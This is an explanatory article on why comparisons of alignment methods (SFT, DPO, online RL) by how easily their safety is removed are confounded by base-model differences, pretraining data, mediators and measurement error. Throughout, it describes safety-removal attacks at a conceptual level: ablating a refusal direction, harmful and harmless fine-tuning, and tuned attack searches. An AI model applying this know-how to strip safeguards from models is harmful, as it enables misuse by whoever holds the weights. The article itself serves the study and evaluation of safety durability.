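# Confounds in comparing alignment methods by how easily their safety is removed

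## What it means to compare alignment methods by how easily safety is removed

Chat models refuse many harmful requests because their developers trained them to. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing. A removal attack is any change to a model's weights, internal states or input that is meant to stop the refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes has the same effect, which counts as accidental removal. Developers can train models to refuse using several methods, and researchers want to know which method produces refusals that last. They often attack released models made with different methods to see which one stops refusing first.

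The OLMo 2 family from the Allen Institute for AI suits such a test because the institute publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gave 60 harmful requests to the checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model. One checkpoint had learned to refuse by imitating example responses (supervised fine-tuning), and others had gone on to preference training and then to reinforcement learning. All of them refused nearly every request. Labunets then averaged each model's internal states over harmful requests, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and removed the resulting direction from the internal states while the model ran. This reduced refusals much less at the supervised checkpoint than at the later ones.

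This seems to be evidence that reinforcement learning makes refusals more fragile, but a result from OpenAI suggests the opposite. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One was from before a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, and the other was from after it. On a general test of misalignment, the earlier model's score fell by 0.36 and the later model's by only 0.08.

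Neither result settles which method makes safety last. Labunets points out that the OLMo checkpoints differ in their objectives, data and training histories. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that their earlier model had skipped the entire round of reinforcement learning, so heavy reinforcement learning of any kind might explain the gap. The two experiments also used different attacks and measured different outcomes, so their results do not contradict each other.

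### The training methods

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Post-training is all the training that follows. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a multi-stage process that uses three kinds of optimisation: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked.

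In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. For safety, each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and each training step makes the tokens of that refusal more probable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse. In the safety version that *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes, the better response refuses and the worse one contains the harmful content. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. DPO measures this change against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO training. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) explains that this comparison keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

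In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. "Online" means that the responses come from the current version of the model as it trains. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, a grader with written criteria, or a program that checks the answer. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model from moving too far from the reference model.

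The usual yardstick for "too far" is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average these logarithms using the first model's probabilities as weights:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose the reference model refuses a request 50% of the time and the trained model refuses it 90% of the time. If we count only "refuses" and "complies" as outputs, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the models were identical. Swapping the models in the formula gives about 0.51, so the direction matters. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses this asymmetry to distinguish SFT from RL. Relative to an ideal model, SFT minimises the divergence in one direction and RL in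 the other.

These differences in mechanism are real, but they need not lead to different refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that neither SFT nor RL from human feedback gives a model much training in refusing after a harmful opening. SFT examples rarely start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Under RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. Both methods therefore act mostly on the first few words of a response. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions in one benchmark. If this account is right, the choice of method could have only a small effect on durability, which other differences between models could easily hide.

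The labels for alignment methods are also imprecise. Qi and colleagues describe safety alignment as typically a mixture of SFT and preference-based methods. A model described by its developer as RL-trained has usually gone through SFT first, as the OLMo 2 checkpoints had, and it may have learned to refuse in either stage.

### Three measures of ease of removal

H(b) denotes a model's harmfulness after an attack with budget b, and H(0) is its harmfulness before any attack. The budget limits how much data and how many training steps, settings and samples the attacker may use. Harmfulness can be measured by an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds, or by a graded score such as StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how compliant, specific and convincing a response is.

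One measure is the final level, H(B), after an attack of fixed budget B. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a version of this for 21 models with public weights. They searched over settings for each attack and kept the highest StrongREJECT score among settings that reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

Another measure is the rise, H(B) − H(0). Jagadeesh and colleagues reported the corresponding drop in each model's alignment scores from their starting points.

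The remaining measure is the budget needed, which is the smallest b at which H(b) reaches a chosen level. *HARC* (2026) compares defences this way. A Llama model with the HARC defence returned to undefended behaviour after about 160 harmful training examples, roughly the same number as an ordinary SFT model, while a rival defence lasted until about 400.

The three can disagree about the same pair of models. The numbers in this table are invented.

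| | Model A (SFT) | Model B (online RL) | More durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness before the attack | 0.05 | 0.30 | |
| Final level, after 200 harmful examples | 0.60 | 0.70 | A |
| Rise | 0.55 | 0.40 | B |
| Examples needed to reach 0.50 | 100 | 100 | neither |

Most of the difficulty in comparing the two models comes from their different starting levels. Model B has less room to rise, so its smaller rise is little evidence that its safety is harder to remove. As a share of the room available, the two rises are nearly equal, at 58% and 57%. The budget needed also depends on the threshold. If it were 0.25 instead of 0.50, model B would need no attack.

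Such disagreements appear in real data. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to be safe using different kinds of example response, then fine-tuned it further on harmless data. The further fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 49% to 75% when the examples were hard refusals, and from 29% to 59% when they were natural responses that explain what is wrong with the request. The natural responses led to a much lower final level but a slightly larger rise, 30 points compared with 26. The disagreement is larger for Mistral-7B. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version started at 0.64 and reached 0.90 under the worst attack, a rise of 0.26. The base version started at 0.31 and ended somewhere between 0.86 and 0.90, so its rise was at least twice as large although it finished no higher.

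Starting levels of safety also differ between training stages within one model family. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the safety of the released stages of OLMo 3 without attacking them. On one benchmark, the instruction-following branch gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of harmful prompts after SFT and to 9.8% after the full sequence of SFT, DPO and RL. If someone attacked those two checkpoints and compared only their final levels, the comparison would include this initial gap.

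A researcher who controls the training can remove the problem by stopping each run at the same refusal rate. Labunets did this in a separate experiment, choosing for each training set the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the test requests. The developer has already set the starting level of a released model, so it is better to report the whole curve H(b), from which readers can calculate all three measures.

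The curve also guards against comparing methods at an uninformative point. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If one method delayed this rise by a couple of steps more than another, the two would look far apart at step three and nearly identical at step ten. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a DPO-trained Llama model whose ASR rose from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and to only 68% after 5,000, so nearly all of the rise came before the first measurement. For this reason, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) recorded 21 points along each attack in *A Few Steps Further*. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate they tried, six models with different defences finished between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 for the undefended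 model. From the final levels alone, the defences would appear to have made almost no difference, and a reader could not tell whether any of them had delayed the attacker.

### Two questions that need different evidence

A company choosing a model to build on, or a regulator worried about misuse, might ask which released model is easiest to strip of its safety. This question is about particular sets of weights, so attacking the released models is the right way to answer it. Differences in size, data or training length need no correction, since they are part of what the company or the attacker gets. Hossain and colleagues answer the question well for the 21 models they tried. Each model had at least one attack that took it above 0.74 while largely preserving its abilities.

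Which method produces more durable safety is a causal question, because the answer depends on what would have happened to the same model had its developer used the other method. For a given base model, let Y(SFT) be the chosen measure of ease of removal after safety training by SFT, and Y(RL) the same measure after safety training by online RL. The quantity of interest is the average of Y(RL) − Y(SFT) over the base models, data and attacks that the claim is meant to cover. Nobody can observe this average by comparing one model trained by SFT with a different model trained by online RL.

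Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a related distinction for attacks that work through prompts. An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate from a particular test. The estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, and claims about safety are claims about estimands. The paper illustrates this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years, those figures describe the patients in the study. Calling the new treatment better requires an inference to other patients and a judgement that three-year survival is the outcome that matters. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other would be meaningless however many patients took part. The paper leaves attacks on weights aside because those need a different set-up, but the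 reasoning carries over. It arguably applies with more force, since the patients in the trial were assigned to treatments at random and released models were not assigned to training methods that way.

The results in *TamperBench* show how little comparing released models reveals about alignment methods. Post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after attack than their base versions. At the four-billion-parameter size, harmfulness averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks, against 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were the more harmful ones, though the difference was very small at the larger sizes. Both findings hold for those models, but the Qwen result can't be attributed to a particular method because Hossain and colleagues classify the details of Qwen's alignment training as unknown.

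An experiment on the causal question starts from one model and trains it several ways. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) roughly follows this design. It applied SFT to LLaMA-7B once, then trained separate versions of that checkpoint with PPO (a form of online RL), DPO and two other preference methods, all on the same mixture of general and safety data. It compared the versions on generalisation, diversity, factuality, conciseness and safety. Adding a removal attack on each version would make the experiment a test of durability.

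Because every version in that design passed through the same SFT stage, the experiment could show what PPO or DPO adds on top of SFT, but not what happens when RL replaces SFT as the source of the refusals. People who ask whether RL makes safety more durable may be asking about either case, and the answers could differ.

### Confounders, mediators and measurement error

A confounder is a factor that differs between the compared models and affects the outcome but is not part of the method under test. One example is the wording of refusals in the training data. Zhang and colleagues used SFT to train models on requests from the BeaverTails collection. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, models that had learned hard refusals went from 42% harmful responses to 80%, while models that had learned natural responses went from 35% to 61%. More natural safety responses also improved retention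 with DPO. So if one developer uses SFT with stock apologies and another uses DPO with varied, specific refusals, the second model may well retain more of its safety, and a reader who knows only the method labels would credit DPO. In a small controlled experiment, Labunets also found that refusals with more varied opening words were harder to remove with the attack on internal states.

A mediator is a factor through which the method itself produces its effect. The most likely candidate is KL divergence from the starting model. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities, and that online RL forgets less than SFT because it tends to stay closer to the base model. The same distance may or may not determine how well refusals survive an attack. If it does, comparing only SFT and RL models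 that have moved equally far excludes any effect RL has by keeping the model closer to its starting point. A result of "no effect" would then mean only that RL has no effect apart from the distance. That can be worth knowing, but a developer choosing a method needs to know its whole effect, including the part that comes through distance. Researchers can easily mistake a mediator for a confounder and correct for it.

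The same factor can be a confounder in one study and a mediator in another. In SFT, whoever builds the dataset chooses the wording of the refusals, so a difference in wording between two SFT datasets isn't caused by the method. In online RL, the model writes the refusals and the reward selects among them. If RL leads to more varied refusals, and varied refusals are harder to remove, then the added variety is part of RL's effect.

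Measurement error is a gap between the recorded score and what the score is supposed to reflect. Hossain and colleagues read through Mistral-7B's outputs and concluded that the base version's low starting score of 0.31 probably came from its poor grasp of instructions. A rambling answer can score low even though the model isn't refusing, so part of the score's large rise under attack may reflect a better ability to answer rather than a loss of safeguards. Errors that affect both models alike mostly make a comparison less precise, while errors that depend on the training method can create a false difference. For example, Latif and colleagues scored visible reasoning and final answers separately because a reasoning model can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is harmful) that reads only the answer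 would make models whose training encourages long reasoning look safer than they are.

Most of the factors that complicate comparisons of released models are confounders, mediators or measurement error. Differences between base models are confounders. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same SFT and DPO to models that differed only in the last part of pretraining, and during DPO one group lost 9.1 percentage points of refusal while the other lost 6.8. Undisclosed training data are confounders of unknown size, and blended training stages make the method labels partly wrong. The amount of training is a confounder when one developer had more computing power, and closer to a mediator when the method needs longer training to work. Distance from the starting model is mainly a mediator. Judge mistakes are measurement error, and so are scoring rules that count repeated attempts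 for one model and a single attempt for the other.

The choice of attack and its budget helps define what the comparison measures, so it doesn't fit neatly under any of the headings. Resistance to the removal of one internal direction and resistance to training on 100 harmful examples are different properties, and a training method could improve one while weakening the other. The choice becomes a source of error when the attacks are unequal, for instance when a researcher tries forty settings against one model and only the default setting against the other.

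## Differences between base models

Two developers can use the same training method on different base models and find that one model's refusals are harder to remove than the other's. Base models differ in size, architecture, and the amount and content of their pretraining text. Large developers usually post-train their own base models, so comparing one company's SFT model with another's RL model also means comparing two pretraining runs.

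### Base and post-trained pairs in TamperBench

TamperBench avoids one common source of unfairness, which is attacking some models harder than others. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 16 ordinary models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and on five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the prompt's numerical representation.

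For each model and each fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of steps and the prompt format. A learning rate that removes one base model's refusals might barely affect another, or wreck it, so a fixed setting would have favoured some models by accident. The prompt attack used one fixed setting because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack.

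The 10% limit on lost ability, measured with the MMLU-Pro test, also matters. Without it, the search for maximum harmfulness reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that would be of little use to an attacker.

The 16 ordinary models form eight pairs, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The two models in a pair should share most of their pretraining, so comparing them removes most of the differences between base models. The table shows average harmfulness after the malicious attacks for the Qwen3 and Llama 3 pairs.

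| Model | Base version | Post-trained version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

A small fine-tuned evaluator produced these scores. The benchmark's main results use GPT-4o-mini with the StrongREJECT rubric, which gave Qwen3-4B a score of 0.76 and its base version 0.84. The gaps are broadly in the same direction under both evaluators but differ in size.

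A researcher who tested only Qwen3 would conclude that post-training leaves some protection after an attack, while one who tested only Llama 3 would conclude that it makes the attacked model worse. The contrast comes mostly from the smaller models, since at eight billion parameters the differences are only 0.03 in either direction.

The rubric helps explain the disagreement. The judge records whether a response refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores the average of its two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of the time and had average ratings of 4.60 and 4.51. Its base version refused 9% of the time and had ratings of 4.76 and 4.65. Putting these averages into the formula roughly reproduces the published scores:

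- Post-trained: 0.85 × (4.555 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.76
- Base: 0.91 × (4.705 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.84

If the post-trained model had refused only 9% of the time and kept its own response quality, it would have scored about 0.81. So about three-fifths of the gap came from the refusals that remained, and the rest from vaguer, less convincing answers. At eight billion parameters, the refusal rates were almost equal (11% and 10%), and most of the small gap came from response quality.

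Response quality also explains much of the Llama result. Both 8B versions refused 10% of the time, but the instruction-tuned one gave slightly more specific and convincing harmful answers. At 1B, the instruction-tuned version also refused less often, at 12% against 20%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made Llama better at answering requests and that this improvement survived the attack. If so, an alignment method that makes a model more helpful could look less durable on this score even if its refusals are just as hard to remove.

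The researchers also read ten responses from some of the models. Before any attack, the 1B Llama base model continued the text of the request instead of replying to it in nine cases. After harmful fine-tuning, it still did this in two cases, and none of the ten was a refusal. Some of the 20% that the judge counted as refusals may therefore have been failures to answer.

The Qwen3 pairs suggest that something in Qwen's post-training changed what attackers could achieve, at least in the smaller models. But Qwen's alignment details are unknown, so the cause could be the training method, the safety data, or a base model on which almost any safety training would have worked well. Even if the details were known, each pair compares post-training with no post-training, so it can't show whether a different method would have done better.

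### Size and amount of pretraining

A small model's safety can seem harder to remove simply because the model gives worse answers. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 on average and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). Most of the difference came from the smaller model's less specific and less convincing answers.

Size may also affect how quickly safety training wears off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use the word "elasticity" for the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretrained behaviour. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, where a closer fit to a dataset means better compression. Further fine-tuning on a small new dataset worsens the fit to both the pretraining data and the alignment data, and the smaller of the two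 loses more:

|D_pre| · Δ_pre ≈ c · |D_align| · Δ_align

Here |D| is the amount of data, Δ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that data, and c is a constant. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both but the stiff one barely stretches. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, and c is about 1, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

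The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular distribution and that the model learns all the datasets jointly, although in practice the training stages come one after another. It also has no term for the training method, so it predicts that safety training will be fragile but not whether SFT or RL will be more fragile.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. With Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B, the models trained on more safe responses started out safer, but they lost safety faster during the unsafe fine-tuning and ended up less safe. They repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger models lost safety faster at first and more slowly afterwards. They also compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and found the same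 pattern in those with more pretraining.

All the safety training in these experiments was SFT, so the differences between the Qwen models and between the TinyLlama checkpoints can't come from the choice of method. If one developer applied SFT to a 7B model and another applied RL to a 0.5B model, the RL model might keep its refusals longer under a short attack for reasons unrelated to RL.

Released models also differ in the amount of pretraining data by much more than the TinyLlama checkpoints did. Meta pretrained Llama-2-7B on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, more than eight times as many. Nobody knows whether the TinyLlama trend continues that far. If it does, comparing one alignment method on Llama 2 with another on Llama 3 would put the method used on Llama 3 at a disadvantage.

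*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect on abilities. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion, after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on several standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. In smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Longer pretraining therefore seems to make a model more sensitive to many kinds of later changes.

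Springer and colleagues measured abilities, not refusals, so it is unclear how their result applies to removing safety. Refusals might also become easier to damage. But an attack would do more harm to the model's knowledge too, so an attacker working under a limit like TamperBench's 10% would have to stop sooner, which could make a heavily pretrained model look more durable. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so the problem may appear later in larger models, or not at all.

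Checkpoints from a single pretraining run differ in more than the amount of text they have seen. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so later checkpoints have also trained at a lower rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this confounder for OLMo. They also pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters in separate runs, lowering the learning rate to zero in each. Models with more pretraining were still more sensitive, so a difference in the final learning rate can't explain that result.

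The learning rate schedule also seems to matter. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to lowering the learning rate, which leaves the pretrained model "sharper", meaning that a small change to its weights raises its error more. The sharper model then forgets more during SFT. Two base models of the same size with the same amount of pretraining could thus respond differently to an attack because their developers chose different schedules. The TinyLlama checkpoints probably differ in this way too, in which case Ji and colleagues' result may partly reflect the learning rate.

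### What the pretraining data contain

Pretraining content can have a much larger effect than any of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on a version without most of the text relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist.

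The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to such threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training. O'Brien and colleagues report that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added in post-training, and note that attackers can usually undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal states on harmful topics. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

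An effect this large could hide any plausible difference between SFT and RL. One developer might filter its pretraining data and use RL, while another uses unfiltered data and SFT. After both models are attacked, the RL model might give much less harmful answers to requests about biological weapons because of the filtering rather than RL.

The result concerns what the models know, not whether they refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions and gave them no chat training. A filtered model could comply with every request and still lack the knowledge to give a dangerous answer. It could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Whether a comparison detects the effect of filtering therefore depends on how responses are scored. StrongREJECT should detect it, because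 a model that lacks the knowledge gives less specific and convincing answers, but a simple count of refusals would miss it.

Filtering can even make a model less safe in other respects. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models differed in when they first received material about harmful topics, which the researchers had rewritten to explain the dangers or turned into examples of refusal. One model received this material from the start. The other three began with safe text only. Two of them received the material after 20% and 60% of pretraining, and the third never did. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received it was the least safe of the four.

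All the models then went through the same post-training, which included refusal examples, and one pass of fine-tuning on maths problems. They still differed in how often they complied with harmful requests, and introducing the material after 20% was among the better choices. Because the later training was the same, this is good evidence that pretraining alone can change how much safety survives harmless fine-tuning. However, the study covers only one model size, and its error bars appear to reflect repeated sampling from each model, so they wouldn't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

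### Refusals in base models

Some models released as base models are not clearly base models, because pretraining may already have taught them to follow instructions or refuse. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a deliberate case, a dataset named RefuseWeb, made by turning the most harmful pages in a web collection into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. A model pretrained on these dialogues has already been trained to refuse before post-training begins.

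Other developers have blurred the line between pretraining and alignment training less openly. Commenters on the online post *Base LLMs Refuse Too* quote the Qwen2 technical report, which states that the model's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. They also quote the report for Google's Gemma 2, whose developers filtered the pretraining data to make unsafe output less likely.

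The post tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. One of them, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half even though Meta had trained it on text from before ChatGPT's release, so copies of ChatGPT's refusals on the web can't be the whole explanation. Many of LLaMA's refusals were of a different kind, in which it claimed not to understand or not to know how to help. In a further test, which one of the post's authors reported in the comments, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of the requests with a plain prompt and all of them with a prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant.

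These rates are rough, since a response counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". But Hossain and colleagues found something similar by reading responses. Before any attack, the base version of Qwen3-4B refused four of ten harmful requests, and the post-trained version refused five and gave incoherent responses to the other five. Ten responses are far too few to estimate a rate, but they give little reason to assume that all of Qwen3's refusals come from post-training.

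Differences between base models affect what an attack has to remove. If fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, as Ji and colleagues argue, then the result depends on that behaviour. Two chat models trained with the same method might each refuse 90% of harmful requests, though one was built on a base model that refuses 48% and the other on a base model that refuses 13%. If harmless fine-tuning returned both fully to their starting points, the first would keep just over half of its refusals and the second about a seventh.

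Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found signs that fine-tuning can pull a model back toward its pretrained version. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples from a harmless dataset, using either those that would change the weights most or those with a moderate effect. The high-impact examples left the model closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.51, versus 0.68) and less safe (an attack success rate of 15.1%, versus 4.9%). Harmful fine-tuning can push a model past its pretrained state, so the base model's refusals probably offer less protection against it. After harmful fine-tuning, the base version of Qwen3-4B refused none of the ten requests.

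Part of what attackers target in a chat model can also come from its base model. Removing a single direction from a chat model's internal states, as Labunets did with OLMo 2, often stops it from refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that this direction already exists in base models, where harmful prompts activate it much as they do in chat models. Safety training seems to use this existing direction rather than create it.

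The effect of removing the refusal direction also varies between model families. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* removed it from the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and both almost stopped refusing. The same procedure failed on LLaMA 1 7B, although it worked on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA 1 7B. How well this attack works on a chat model may therefore depend partly on what the model learned in pretraining. Labunets avoided this problem by comparing stages of one model family, but comparing an SFT model from one family with an RL model from another would not avoid it.

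### When the effect of a method depends on the starting model

The base model can also change the effect of the training method itself, not just add to it or subtract from it. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) applied SFT to two models using STAR-1, a dataset of safety examples with long written reasoning. On a benchmark where higher scores mean safer answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 0.39, rising from 0.37 to 0.76, while IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview gained 0.02.

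Granite started with a higher score, but the DeepSeek model overtook it, so Granite still had room to improve. Jia and colleagues think the data suited the DeepSeek model better. The STAR-1 responses came from DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs DeepSeek had also used to train the smaller model. To check this explanation, they measured the probability each model assigned to the least predictable parts of the examples. The DeepSeek model assigned them a higher probability, which fits the explanation. But Granite also has a different architecture and training history, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the match with the data.

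If the explanation is right, the choice of SFT data could distort comparisons between SFT and online RL. In online RL, a model learns from its own responses, so it never has to imitate unfamiliar text. A researcher who used STAR-1 to compare the methods on Granite might find a large advantage for RL mostly because STAR-1 is a poor choice of SFT data for that model.

Jia and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B with several methods. The next table gives the resulting models' scores on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests. CPO is a preference method that learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. The RL runs used the prompts from STAR-1 and a separate reward model.

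| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 data | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 data | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 data | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Online RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The advantage of one alignment method over another can depend on the base model, though it doesn't always. When both methods used the R2D-R1 data, CPO did no better than SFT on the DeepSeek model but beat it by 0.12 on Qwen3-8B. SFT on STAR-1, the better SFT dataset, clearly beat CPO on DeepSeek but narrowly lost to it on Qwen3-8B. Online RL beat SFT on STAR-1 by 0.07 on both models.

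These scores measure how safe the models were after training. Jia and colleagues didn't try to remove that safety, so their experiment can't show whether its durability varies in the same way. None of the three starting models was strictly a base model, since each had already gone through some post-training.

Bach and colleagues measured durability under harmless fine-tuning. They trained three chat models in turn on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, using the same settings for each. The attack success rate averaged over the four stages was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had started at 2.1% and 3.2%, so differences in initial safety don't explain the gap between them.

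Elastic weight consolidation, a defence that discourages changes to the weights that matter most for what a model has already learned, reduced the average ASR from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5 but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama. A team that tested it on only one of these models would probably reach a different conclusion depending on which model it chose. Bach and colleagues suggest that such differences reflect either the models' alignment procedures or their architectures, but they could not tell which because they tested finished chat models.

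When effects vary like this, the average difference between SFT and RL depends on which base models are included. A result from one base model is still informative, but it may not hold for other models. *Similar Models Learn Differently* suggests that even closely related models can differ somewhat, since its models shared most of their pretraining but lost different amounts of refusal during the same DPO training.

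### Why testing more released models does not solve the problem

Attacking more models does not average out the differences between them when every model in a family uses the same method. Suppose family A contains only SFT models, which average 0.82 on harmfulness after an attack, and family B contains only online RL models, which average 0.72. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row is equally consistent with the observed gap of 0.10.

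| Explanation | Effect of RL instead of SFT | Effect of family B instead of A | Total gap | Predicted score for family A with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the method matters | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.72 |
| Only the family matters | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| RL makes safety less durable, but family B is much more robust | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.87 |

The only measured quantity is the total gap, which is the sum of two unknown effects. Testing a hundred more models from each family would measure the gap very precisely but would not rule out any of the three explanations. Distinguishing between them would require the models in the last column, which nobody has released.

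Adding families makes the comparison between methods more precise than adding models from the same families does, but the improvement is slow. Suppose that harmfulness after an attack varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.08, for reasons unrelated to the method. With n families for each method, the standard error of the difference between the methods is at least 0.08 × √(2/n), however many models each family contains. That is about 0.065 with three families per method and 0.025 with twenty, so a true difference of 0.05 would need around twenty families per method to reach twice its standard error. TamperBench's 16 ordinary models come from three families in total.

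Even twenty families probably wouldn't be enough, because a developer's choice of method is likely to be related to other things that affect the results. A developer that can afford large-scale RL can probably also afford more pretraining and better data filters, and these advantages would favour RL in every family that uses it. Families also overlap. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has a Qwen base model but was trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so it is hard to say which family it belongs to.

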